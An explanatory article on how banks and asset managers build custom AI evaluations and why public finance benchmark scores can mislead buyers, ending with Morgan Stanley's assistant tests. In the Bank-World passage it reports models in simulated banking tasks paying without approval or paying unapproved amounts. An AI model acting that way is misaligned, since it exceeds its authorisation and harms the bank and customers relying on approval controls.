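# Custom evaluations in banking and asset management: testing AI on a firm's own tasks before choosing or tuning a model

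## What a custom evaluation is and how a firm builds one

Banks and asset managers use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, to search research notes, draft replies to clients and pull terms out of contracts. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. A firm can check with a custom evaluation ("eval" for short), a repeatable test of an AI system that the firm writes from its own tasks, data and standards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an eval as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to its output. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the inputs and agreeing on how to grade the outputs.

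The banks Morgan Stanley, Nubank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the asset manager BlackRock, and the hedge funds Balyasny and Bridgewater have each published information on how they tested or chose their AI systems. Much of it comes from the firms or their suppliers, who chose what to disclose, so it helps to know first what a full evaluation contains.

### Benchmarks, monitoring and business results

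A public benchmark is a published test with fixed questions and scoring, used to compare models in general. It can point a buyer to a promising model, but it doesn't test that model on the buyer's own tasks. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a set of answers to practitioners' questions by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a paid course on the subject, gives the example of a company that builds an assistant to cancel orders. The company needs to know whether the assistant picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A high score on graduate-level science questions gives little information about either, because the benchmark has no access to the company's systems. A custom evaluation tests the whole system: the model, the prompt (the written instructions it receives), the code around it, and any retrieval (finding passages in a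 document store and giving them to the model with the question).

Live monitoring starts once real people use the system. Staff sample its answers, count errors and follow up on complaints. This catches problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after users have run into them, and staff usually have no prewritten correct answer to compare against. Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results.

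Management ultimately cares about business measures, such as hours saved or clients kept, but these can look good while the work gets worse. A tool might save an analyst four hours a week but omit a clause from one in ten contracts. According to hamel.dev, business measures can be easier to compare from year to year than eval scores, because a firm keeps changing its test questions while the meaning of revenue stays the same.

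### The parts

A firm first writes down its objective. "Good performance" is too vague, because two people can read the same output and disagree about whether it was good. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives a more specific objective for a system that labels the mood of social media posts. The system must reach a stated accuracy score on 10,000 posts, no more than one in ten of its errors may be worse than an inconvenience, and 95% of its replies must take less than 200 milliseconds. The last target limits latency, the time from a request to the finished answer.

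The golden set is a collection of example inputs paired with the answers or judgments that the firm's experts accept as right. Advice on its size looks contradictory until one asks what the set is for. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to a system tend to have large effects that a small set will show. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to rerun after every change, with the caution that its own small test suites are not big enough to estimate how reliable a system will be in use. For that purpose there is a standard formula, which Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, apply to language models:

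n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here n is the number of test items, m the score the firm expects, ε the margin of error it will accept, and z a constant for the level of confidence (1.96 for 95%). A firm that expects 80% accuracy and wants to measure that to within 5 percentage points needs about 246 items. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of items needed.

The quality of the test items matters as much as their number. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on each item, because ambiguous questions add noise to the score. The set should also include cases where the right response is to do nothing. If a team tests only whether its assistant searches the web when it should, the assistant may end up searching for everything.

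Next, the firm splits the golden set. It uses development examples to write and revise the prompt, and holds out a test set that it uses only for measuring. This guards against overfitting. Each time somebody looks at the results and adjusts the prompt, a little information about those examples leaks into the system, and after enough rounds it does well on them and worse on anything new. This happens even when nobody pastes the examples into the prompt, according to hamel.dev. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) uses such a split in a case study for Germany's central bank, which must decide whether securities are acceptable as collateral. The study had 413 prospectuses, 268 for training and 145 for testing, and two annotators had marked up each test document.

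Graders turn outputs into scores. The simplest method is exact match, which compares the output with the accepted answer. It suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, such as an example in an OpenAI developer guide in which a model sorts support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". Code checks are a little more flexible. A script can test whether a figure falls within a tolerance or whether a cited page exists. Both methods are fast, but both can mark correct answers wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a public benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the accepted answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some unclear tasks and ran it in a less restrictive setup. Anthropic has an interest in the higher score, but any firm that grades financial figures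 by exact match can expect the same problem.

Grading open-ended answers takes judgment. Human experts do it best, but slowly and at some expense. They can also write a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. The firm has to check whether the judge agrees with the experts, which depends a lot on how the firm words the instructions. In the central bank study, the judge accepted the German for "debt securities" as a match for "bearer bond" because Hamotskyi and colleagues had instructed it to treat subtypes of an instrument as equivalent. That rule may be fine for their purpose, but a lawyer drafting a bond would not accept the match.

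The pass mark is the score a system must reach. An average alone makes a poor pass mark because it can hide a very low score on one quality. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026), a scoring scheme by an investment-banking practitioner, rates each output from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including factual accuracy, numerical consistency and whether a reviewer can trace each claim to its source. Its default pass mark for high-stakes work is an average of at least 4.0 with no quality below 3. hamel.dev advises against such scales because graders disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. It recommends pass-or-fail checks instead, with one pass rate for failures that should block a release and another for failures the firm can tolerate. Repeating the tests also matters, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. In Anthropic's example,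 a system that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Finally, the firm keeps a regression suite, a set of tests that it reruns after every change to catch anything the change has broken. The system should pass nearly all of them. The firm moves hard items into the suite once the system passes them reliably.

Many teams have no evaluation like this. The practitioners in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) often kept their test cases as a plain list in a shared document. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports that practitioners want automated evaluation but still rely heavily on human judgment, including developers' own intuition.

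### OpenAI's cycle: specify, measure, improve

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (November 2025) is a short primer for managers on custom evaluations. It distinguishes "frontier evals", which OpenAI's researchers use to measure models across many fields, from "contextual evals", which fit one organisation's product or workflow, and describes a three-step cycle for contextual evals.

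In the specify step, a small team of technical staff and experts in the work writes down the system's purpose in plain terms. OpenAI's example is "Convert qualified inbound emails into scheduled demos while staying on brand." The team maps the workflow, marks each point where the system has to make a decision, and states what success looks like there and what to avoid. This work produces dozens of example inputs with the outputs the team wants, which form the golden set. OpenAI does not expect the team to get this right by planning alone, so it recommends building an early version quickly, reviewing 50 to 100 of its outputs, and counting the errors of each type. For a bank's contract reader, the team might count 20 wrong dates, 9 missed clauses and 2 invented ones, and would then know which errors its test has to catch.

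The team tests the system in near-real conditions, using real cases wherever possible and including rare ones where a mistake would be expensive. OpenAI allows LLM judges but says an expert should audit them regularly and read the system's logs directly. It also warns that a rubric can give too much weight to superficial qualities.

To make improvements, the team changes the prompt, the data the system can access, or the test itself, then runs the evaluation again. After launch, the team logs inputs and outputs, sends doubtful or costly cases to experts, and adds their judgments to the golden set. OpenAI presents evals as a complement to A/B tests of customer-facing products.

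OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending evals, because a customer with a good test is likely to use its models more. The primer has no figures comparing firms with and without evals, and OpenAI says that "definitive processes have yet to emerge". Still, most of the advice applies whichever company's model a firm buys, and hamel.dev, written by people who sell teaching rather than models, also treats reading outputs and sorting the errors as central. They report spending 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects, while the primer gives no indication that the work could take that much time.

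### Why write the test before choosing or tuning a model

If a team writes the test first, it defines success before anyone has a stake in the result. A team that has already spent three months on a system that scores 88% will tend to find a pass mark of 85% reasonable. Writing the test also exposes disagreements. As Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an awkward case differently, and they have to settle the difference to write a golden set. Practitioners disagree about how complete a test can be before anyone has seen an output, but a first version takes little effort and the team can revise it.

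A common test also compares rival models on the same documents and questions, with the same grader, and records price and speed alongside accuracy. *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with slightly better accuracy may be too slow or too expensive to use. The firm can reuse the test when the next model comes out. Anthropic says teams with evals can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. It gives no data for this and profits when customers upgrade, though the reasoning is hard to fault.

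The third reason is money. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task, takes data and effort, and many tasks do not need it. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends writing evals and getting a baseline first, then improving the prompt, and fine-tuning only for some uses. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* compares fine-tuning to attending class for months before an exam, and retrieval to having the textbook open during it. If a model's errors come from missing facts, fine-tuning will not help much.

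The same guide shows why a firm should measure whether each step helps. In one test, models corrected errors in Icelandic sentences. They were scored from 0 to 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely the output's wording overlaps with a reference text. GPT-4 scored 62 with instructions alone and 70 with three examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised its score to 87. OpenAI then added retrieval, which supplies the model with relevant material, and the score fell by four points. These are old models and a single task, but without a test, a team would probably have kept the retrieval step because adding relevant material sounds like an improvement.

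A firm has reason to keep its test in its own files, for example as a golden set in a spreadsheet, because suppliers can restrict or shut down their tools. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, and its developer guide gives November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform.

### An invented example: covenants in loan agreements

This example uses an imaginary bank and made-up numbers. The bank has thousands of loan agreements and wants a system to extract the covenants, which are promises the borrower makes for the life of the loan. A typical covenant limits the borrower's debt to a multiple of its earnings. If the bank notices that the borrower has broken a covenant, it may be able to renegotiate the loan or demand repayment.

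Credit staff choose 100 agreements and write five questions about each. They keep each agreement's questions together when they split the set, using 20 agreements (100 questions) for development and holding out 80 (400 questions). If questions about one agreement were in both sets, the team could tune its prompt to that agreement's odd drafting and inflate the final score. Of the 400 held-out questions, 300 are about a covenant that exists and 100 are about one that does not.

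Two sample items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the highest permitted ratio of net debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), and how often does the bank test it? | What minimum interest cover (earnings divided by interest due) must the borrower maintain? |
| Accepted answer | 4.50 to 1, falling to 4.00 to 1 from June 30, 2027; quarterly | None. The agreement has no such covenant. |
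| Source | Clause 21.2(a), as the second amendment changed it | Full agreement and both amendments |
| What it tests | Whether the system finds the amendment; the original clause said 5.00 to 1 | Whether the system invents a covenant because most loans have one |

The models are given the agreements in full, because a bank especially needs to know whether they can find a covenant deep in a long document. Ahuja, whose tasks include extracting covenants and other debt terms from bond prospectuses, cut every document to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) so that all the models got identical inputs. Ahuja names this as the biggest threat to the validity of the scores, because the models were never tested on covenants deep in a 200-page document.

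Two credit officers answer every question separately, and a third settles disagreements. At ten minutes a question, the two need about 167 hours in total, which will be the most expensive part of the exercise.

An answer is scored as accurate if the covenant, figures and dates are right and the cited clause supports them. The citation matters because a system can be right for the wrong reason. When Hamotskyi and colleagues tested systems on the central bank's prospectuses, a system could extract the wrong principal amount and still correctly conclude that the amount was fixed, so they scored the extracted values as well as the final decision. In the invented bank, a script compares figures and dates after converting "4.5x" and "4.50:1" to the same form, and a credit officer reads the answers the script cannot settle.

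The bank counts format faults separately from accuracy, so an answer with the right content in the wrong format is still accurate. A missed covenant, where the system answers "none" although the agreement has one, counts as an error and also has its own strict limit, because it is much harder to notice than a format fault. A badly formatted ratio looks wrong on the screen or makes the next program reject it, and somebody fixes it in a minute. But a missed covenant looks like a correct "none", so nobody opens the agreement to check, the ratio never enters the bank's monitoring system, and the borrower can break its promise for a year before anyone finds out. An invented covenant is also an error, but a less dangerous one, because somebody will look for the clause and not find it.

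Before it runs any model, the bank writes down its limits for the held-out set:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | At least 95% (380 of 400) |
| Missed covenants | At most 1% of covenants that exist (3 of 300) |
| Format faults | At most 5% (20 of 400) |
| Cost | At most $2 per agreement |
| Latency | 95% of answers within 30 seconds |

The latency limit is set for an analyst waiting at the screen; a job that runs overnight could have a much higher one. Limits like this rule out some models, since the average time per call ranged from 10 to 84 seconds across the four models that Ahuja timed in May 2026.

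A real system gives some idea of how demanding the accuracy limits are. The better of the two models that Hamotskyi and colleagues tested had a precision of 91% on whole prospectuses, against 70% for the older method, so about one in eleven of the securities it classed as eligible was not. It found 82% of the eligible ones. The researchers call this profile conservative because it leans towards rejecting good collateral over accepting bad, which is the right bias for a central bank. Both models dated from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but the imaginary bank has no reason to assume that it will pass at the first attempt.

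A system that passes could still have a higher true error rate than the test shows. By the formula above, a score of 95% on 400 questions has a margin of about 2 points either way. The result for missed covenants is less certain because it rests on so few misses. A system that misses 3 of 300, or 1%, could have a true miss rate of nearly 3%. The formula also treats the questions as independent, which is not quite true, because one badly scanned agreement can spoil all five of its answers. If the bank needs to be sure that no more than 1% of covenants are missed, it has to label more agreements or have people double-check every "none".

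The team experiments on the 100 development questions and freezes the prompt before running the held-out 400. If the system fails, the team can go back to development, but it cannot keep retesting on the same 400 questions until something passes. After a few rounds, those would effectively be development questions too, and the bank would need new agreements for the final test.

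## Public finance benchmarks and why their scores can mislead a buyer

A firm with its own test still has to decide which models to run through it, and public benchmark scores are the obvious place to start. They are free and cover dozens of models, and many newer benchmarks use financial tasks instead of general knowledge. But each score depends on the benchmark's questions, its grading method and the software around the model, and changing any of these can change which model ranks first.

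### Four tests of financial work

FinanceBench, published by Islam and colleagues in 2023, has 10,231 questions about listed companies. It is built around looking up single facts in the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong models struggled with it at the time. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models had largely mastered this kind of lookup by August 2026, and it classes FinanceBench as entirely easy. The paper comes from Samaya, a company with its own AI system for investment research.

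*BizFinBench.v2* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 28,860 questions from users of financial platforms, covering Chinese and US shares. The tasks include finding out why a share price jumped, checking a figure, calculating an indicator and forecasting a closing price to within 1%. GPT-5 scored highest with 61.5%, followed by Gemini 3 with 61.3%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The paper compares these scores with a "practical business requirement" of 84.8%, which is the average score of two financial experts invited to take the test, not a pass mark set by a bank. On forecasting the closing price, the experts scored 32.3% and GPT-5 scored 32.1%, so the experts' average is a poor guide to how well a system must do on any particular task.

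FORCE-Bench, which Microsoft published in July 2026, is closer to the work of a finance department. Of its 251 questions, 100 are about money that a company owes or is owed, such as a customer's outstanding balance on a given date. The system has to find these answers in Microsoft's accounting software, which the researchers filled with invented records. Another 126 are about listed companies' results, and 25 ask for a full company profile. The time limit is 60 seconds per question, or 300 seconds for a profile.

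An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scores each response from 0 to 1 against a list of statements about what a finance professional would expect. The statements fall under eight headings: accuracy, citations, clarity, depth, groundedness (whether the sources the system retrieved support its claims), recency, relevance and structure.

| System | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Finance Agent | 0.77 | 0.80 |
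| GPT 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Microsoft developed the agent and the test together, and Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the agent's lead. The overall score also reflects correctness less than a buyer might assume, because it gives layout as much weight as accuracy, and the researchers measured accuracy only on the 100 accounting questions.

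*DeepFinance* (November 2026) tests 22 model configurations on the research an investor does before a large deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 54.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 54.3%, but the differences among these four are not statistically significant. Costs differed much more. A completed task cost $8.63 with Opus 5.5 and $1.17 with GPT-6.1 Sol, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $12.02 per task and scored only 45.6%.

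### Different documents and different rules

Financial rules vary by country, and a model that is good in general may still make mistakes on the rules a buyer needs. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on recent Japanese finance exams. The strongest model with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4%, 10.2 points behind GPT-6 Astra. On a coding benchmark, Kimi's developer reports 65.7% for its model and 58.2% for Astra, so a bank in Tokyo that chose between them by coding scores would have picked the one that did worse on the Japanese finance exams.

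Exam questions also differ greatly from daily work. In *Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test with about 14,000 questions from 14 professional exams, nine of them Chinese. They warn that an institution can learn little from high benchmark scores about whether a model will speed up credit approval or catch new kinds of fraud. They added 3,000 questions based on practical business tasks to narrow this gap, but scores on those still don't measure whether a model makes loan approval faster.

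Even within one country and one job, a benchmark's average score depends on its mix of tasks. The Samaya test has 220 research requests, about a third of which ask for financial data, mostly from SEC filings. Systems did far worse on requests to screen the market for companies that fit a description, and the best system scored only 33% on these. An average over all 220 requests would badly mislead a fund that mainly needs screening.

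A public benchmark sets one standard for all its users, as *FinAutoRubric* (2026) points out, and an institution may have another. If a bank's credit policy counts leases as debt, a model that leaves them out could be right on the public test and wrong at the bank. Benchmark makers face the same problem. Pauli and colleagues did not score accuracy on listed companies, partly because sources define the same ratio differently. For example, a price-to-earnings ratio can use last year's earnings or next year's forecast. A public test has no good way to choose between such definitions, but a firm can quickly settle the matter by writing its own into the golden set.

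### Leaked questions and hindsight

Once a benchmark is on the web, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. That model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen without the developer intending it, and the buyer usually can't tell from the score. A leak also distorts rankings, because it helps only the models trained on the leaked material.

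Test makers deal with this in different ways. Samaya published all 220 requests with the grading code, and kept about 4,300 more for internal use and later releases. Vals AI, a company that runs AI leaderboards, published only 27 examples for its original Finance Agent Benchmark, which has 537 questions according to *FinFIRST* (2026). Keeping questions private protects the test from leaks, but a buyer then cannot check whether they are good or resemble the buyer's own. *JFinBench* partly avoids this trade-off by using the latest exams, which can be newer than the models.

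Hindsight is another problem for finance benchmarks. Training data from 2026 may include a company's 2025 results, so a model trained on it could answer what looks like a forecasting question from memory. Zhang and colleagues left out forecasting questions and put a date on every request. They still expect their test to become less useful, because future models will have trained on material from after those dates and may answer without doing the research.

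A model can memorize the results of large listed companies from the web during training without ever having seen the benchmark. This is a milder problem than a leak, but it may matter more to a bank. Pauli and colleagues counted how often each model used a search or lookup tool on questions about listed companies, and the median for Claude Opus 4.7 was zero. They think it was often answering from memory, though their software may have missed some of the calls. A model can't have memorized a private loan agreement it has never seen, so a score that rests partly on memory will overstate how well the model handles the bank's own files.

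### Easy tests and faulty questions

A test is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. The remaining gaps between them are then too small to mean much, even if the models differ a lot on harder work. In a materials science example from *FrontierMat* (2026), two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test but were 18.7 points apart on a harder one. The same is happening in finance. On *JFinBench*, the two leaders score between 96% and 100% on every exam except the one for tax accountants, where the best score is 79.4%. A buyer comparing those two models would learn most from the tax accountant exam.

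Samaya also bases its claim that FinanceBench is easy on a measurement of question difficulty. Three LLM judges compared pairs of questions by how much searching and reasoning each would take an analyst, and the researchers combined the verdicts into a single scale. For 27 questions with known solving times, the median time for human experts rose from 20 minutes in the easiest quarter to 60 in the hardest, so the scale tracks human effort to some extent. Samaya benefits if older tests look too easy, but the result is plausible for a test of looking up single facts.

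A saturated test can still be useful. If a firm only needs a system to find single figures in annual reports, and the leading models all score highly on that task, any of them will probably do, and the firm can choose by price and speed.

Faulty questions matter most near the top of the scale. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably been exposed to the key. I have no finance example, but I have one from medicine.

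*From Small to Large* (2026) ran twelve language models on medical exam questions and found 107 that all twelve got wrong. Three published examples look like faults in the test. One question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, one has a correct option too garbled to read, and on the third every model picked the same answer but the answer key gave a different one. No clinician has reviewed them, so the researchers say only that the questions deserve a check.

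A question can be sound even if every model fails it, though. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a set of simulated banking tasks, four models failed one task in all 32 attempts. In the attempt that Rupawalla traced, the model made an ordinary mistake that a bank would want to know about. It read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn, but left that amount out when calculating how much remained.

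The grading can also be at fault, as with the rejected "96.12" in Anthropic's CORE-Bench run. The problem is less obvious in FORCE-Bench, where the Claude models scored near zero for groundedness on two of the three task types because the test software had not captured the sources they used. Pauli and colleagues say the low scores do not necessarily mean that the facts were wrong, but they still count towards the overall result. Without groundedness, the lead of Microsoft's agent over Claude Opus 4.7 shrinks from about 0.16 to 0.12.

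### The software around the model

A model needs software to search, open files and calculate, and the choice of software can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on the same 220 requests, first with each model's built-in web search and then with a set of finance tools that included SEC filings, market prices and a calculator. Experts had broken each request into yes-or-no criteria, averaging about 52 per request. An answer's score is the share of criteria it met, as decided by majority vote of three LLM judges.

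| Model | Web search only | Finance tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |

GPT 5.5 more than doubled its score and rose from last place to a close second, while Gemini's score didn't improve. A buyer who saw only the web search scores would have dropped GPT 5.5. Samaya's system, with its own tools and data, beat every other combination with 56.0%. That figure needs an outside check because Samaya wrote the test, but the comparison among the other companies' models doesn't depend on it.

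Time limits can also reverse a ranking. When Pauli and colleagues let the models reason for longer but kept the 60-second limit, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.27 for accuracy and the smaller, faster Haiku 4.5 scored 0.40. Opus had been running out of time in the middle of its searches, and it scored higher than Haiku when the limit was 300 seconds. In the main results, Opus scored 0.56 with a 60-second limit, apparently because it reasoned less and finished more often. The right setting depends on whether an employee is waiting for the answer, which a leaderboard can't take into account.

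Scores also depend on the wording of the instructions. Guo and colleagues reran their questions with an instruction to reason step by step. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 39.5% to 13.7%, DeepSeek-R1's rose from 41.5% to 50.4%, and GPT-5 dropped from first place to third. The size of Claude's fall suggests a problem with the format of its answers as much as with its reasoning, but a buyer using that prompt would have had the same problem.

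A model's score also depends on how the test gives credit. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, as of June 2026, the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, but no model reached 46% when an answer had to be perfect. The choice of judge affects scores too. GPT-5.2 rated the clarity of the same Haiku responses 0.10 to 0.13 lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did. The two judges largely agreed on which accounting answers were more accurate, so rankings can stay the same even when a change of judge shifts the absolute scores.

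Some newer tests score the model and its software as one product. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 several times, each time inside a different agent program. These results are more useful to a buyer, provided they include the program the buyer will use.

### One try or every try

Most leaderboards report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured consistency, using 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each prompt repeatedly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants.

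These tasks aren't financial, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for a system that reads text. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had got wrong, so the test tends to exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy work in general. It still shows that a score of 97% can hide considerable inconsistency.

*Bank-World* finds much larger gaps on banking tasks. Four models each attempted 50 tasks eight times. In 25 of the tasks, the model received a single set of instructions. In the other 25, a simulated bank employee supplied information and approved payments. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. The first two columns of results cover the single-instruction tasks. The last column covers nine tasks with the simulated employee and counts attempts in which the model paid without approval or paid a different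 amount from the one approved.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed all eight times | Attempts with approval failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 | 13 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 | 11 of 61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 | 17 of 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 | 0 of 67 |

Opus and Gemini are 3.5 points apart on single attempts, yet Opus passed six tasks every time and Gemini passed none. To measure what happens in between, Rupawalla calculates the chance that k attempts picked from the eight all passed. If a model passed a task c times, that chance is

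C(c, k) / C(8, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. A model that passed six times out of eight has a 75% pass rate, but only a 54% chance (15/28) that two attempts picked at random both passed. Averaged over all 25 tasks, Sol's rate falls from 55% for one attempt to 44% for two and 36% for four.

Grok ranks last in the table by pass rate, but it is the only model with no approval failures, so a bank that cares most about unauthorised payments would want to look at it more closely. The result needs some caution because Grok also played the simulated employee, which may have given it an advantage. Another reason for caution is that GPT-6.1 Sol was the main judge, although Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with it on about 98% of full passes. *Bank-World* has a single author, who keeps the tasks private.

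Some of the errors were consistent. In one task the models had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models double-charged the fees, in 27 of 32 attempts altogether, and 23 of those attempts left the customer $344.20 short. Repeating a test shows a buyer which errors are occasional and which happen nearly every time. The consistent errors are easier to fix because a rule or a code check can catch them.

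*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses two terms from psychological testing to describe how stable a benchmark's results are. Test-retest reliability means that the same prompt gives the same result when run again, and parallel-forms reliability means that the result stays the same when irrelevant details change. A benchmark without that stability cannot predict behaviour even in its own narrow setting, let alone at a bank.

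### Why a good ranking can fail on a shortlist

Suppose none of these problems applied, and a public test measured exactly the ability that a bank needs. It could still be nearly useless for choosing among the best few models. Treat each score as the model's true ability plus some random noise, and suppose that the public test and the bank's own test have equal and independent noise. The two sets of scores then have only the ability in common, and their correlation is

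r = A² / (A² + N²)

where A is the spread (standard deviation) of ability among the models and N is the standard deviation of the noise.

In a made-up example, the noise is 4 points. If ability has a spread of 15 points across a whole market of strong and weak models, the correlation between the two tests is 225/241, or 0.93. On a shortlist of good models with a spread of 2 points, the same tests have a correlation of 4/20, or 0.20. If ability and noise follow bell curves, the tests would agree on the better of two randomly chosen models about 88% of the time in the whole market and about 56% of the time on the shortlist, compared with 50% by chance.

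These numbers are realistic. In *DeepFinance*, the 95% interval around the leading score runs from 49.5 to 66.2, which implies a standard error of about 4 points, and the top four models are within 3.3 points of each other. Some of that error comes from questions that are hard for every model, and it cancels out when the models are compared question by question. The researchers made that comparison and still could not tell the top four apart.

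The top scores on other leaderboards are just as close. On Vals AI's *CorpFin leaderboard*, now archived, the top five models are within 2.3 points of each other. Claude Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.1 by 1.9 points but costs four times as much per unit of text it reads, with almost the same latency. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of work with company data, Claude Opus 5.5 has a clear lead, but the scores don't distinguish the three models behind it.

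Models with similar averages can also be good at different things. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering test, the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on individual tasks have a correlation of only 0.42. They differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Finance tests have similar splits. In *Investor's Last Exam* (2026), Astra leads Opus overall, 68.1 to 66.9, but Opus is better at calculation and Astra at reconciling figures. For a firm whose task is mostly one or the other, that difference matters more than the 1.2 points between the totals.

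Public scores are better for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing from it. A model that trails by 20 points on several financial tests is unlikely to come first on the bank's own tests, so the bank can skip testing it. Public tests can also justify adding a cheap model to the list. In *Investor's Last Exam*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.9 points lower than Opus but cost $0.36 a task, compared with $7.96 for Opus. Commonwealth Bank of Australia makes public scores more useful by reweighting them for banking.

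### Public scores beside private results

A firm can directly check how well public scores predict performance on its own tasks by running the same models through a public test and its private one, then comparing the results. Hebbia, which builds AI for financial research, runs every new Claude model through a private test. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Claude Fable 5 beat the model it would replace by the widest margin Hebbia's researcher had measured. Accuracy on questions about financial documents rose by about 20% in relative terms, while the match between citations and sources hardly changed.

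Public tests also ranked Fable 5 above Claude Opus 4.8. With the finance tools in Samaya's test, Fable 5 scored 49.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.0%, and Vals AI put Fable 5 ahead by 2.4 points. A Claude customer who upgraded because of those scores would have made the right choice by Hebbia's measure. But Anthropic published the story to promote Claude, and it compares only Claude models, so it can't show whether public scores would rank Claude correctly against its competitors.

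Guo and colleagues tested six models on answering questions and on managing simulated portfolios at real market prices. GPT-5 scored highest on the questions but had the worst portfolio result, a loss of 13.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 points lower on the questions and gained 47.3%. This is weak evidence against the question scores, because results from one stretch of trading depend heavily on luck. DeepSeek-R1's portfolio also fell 53% from its peak at one point, and a simple rule of buying the five shares with the most momentum gained 101.7%. The results are better evidence that answering questions about shares and managing a portfolio are different tasks.

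A firm with a golden set can run half a dozen models on it and compare the results with their public scores. It should choose the models carefully, because including two obsolete ones that rank last on both lists will produce a high correlation, for the reason the formula gives, without helping the firm decide which current model to buy.

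## Morgan Stanley: evaluations for an adviser's assistant

Morgan Stanley chose OpenAI as its supplier before it built its tests. Sal Cucchiara, who runs technology for the bank's wealth management arm, met OpenAI's leaders in 2022 and decided that they were "way ahead of everybody else", according to The Decoder's *Morgan Stanley launches OpenAI chatbot for investment advice*. That summer, months before ChatGPT came out, the two companies signed an agreement that gave the bank priority access to product development for wealth management.

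Morgan Stanley's advisers had long struggled to find information in the bank's documents. Staff had spent several years writing 10,000 questions and answers for older virtual assistants, which could still handle only 10 to 20% of what people asked. These figures come from an interview with Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI solutions team, in Mishra's *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (2025). Scale AI, which published the interview, sells data and software for building AI systems. The best-known account of the tests is an OpenAI customer story, *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, which is undated and has fewer numbers. Both publishers benefit if the project looks like a success.

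### The assistant

By September 2022 the bank had a proof of concept that could search its procedures and research reports. Elliott's team asked it how to open a client account and got an answer that looked good. But nobody on the team was a financial adviser, so they couldn't tell whether it left out a critical step. The team brought in advisers and support staff to ask their own questions and rate the answers, then sorted the bad answers into inaccurate, incomplete and invented. They also made the system cite its source and asked these experts whether it was the right one. Many of the failures were search problems, which better instructions to the model would not have fixed.

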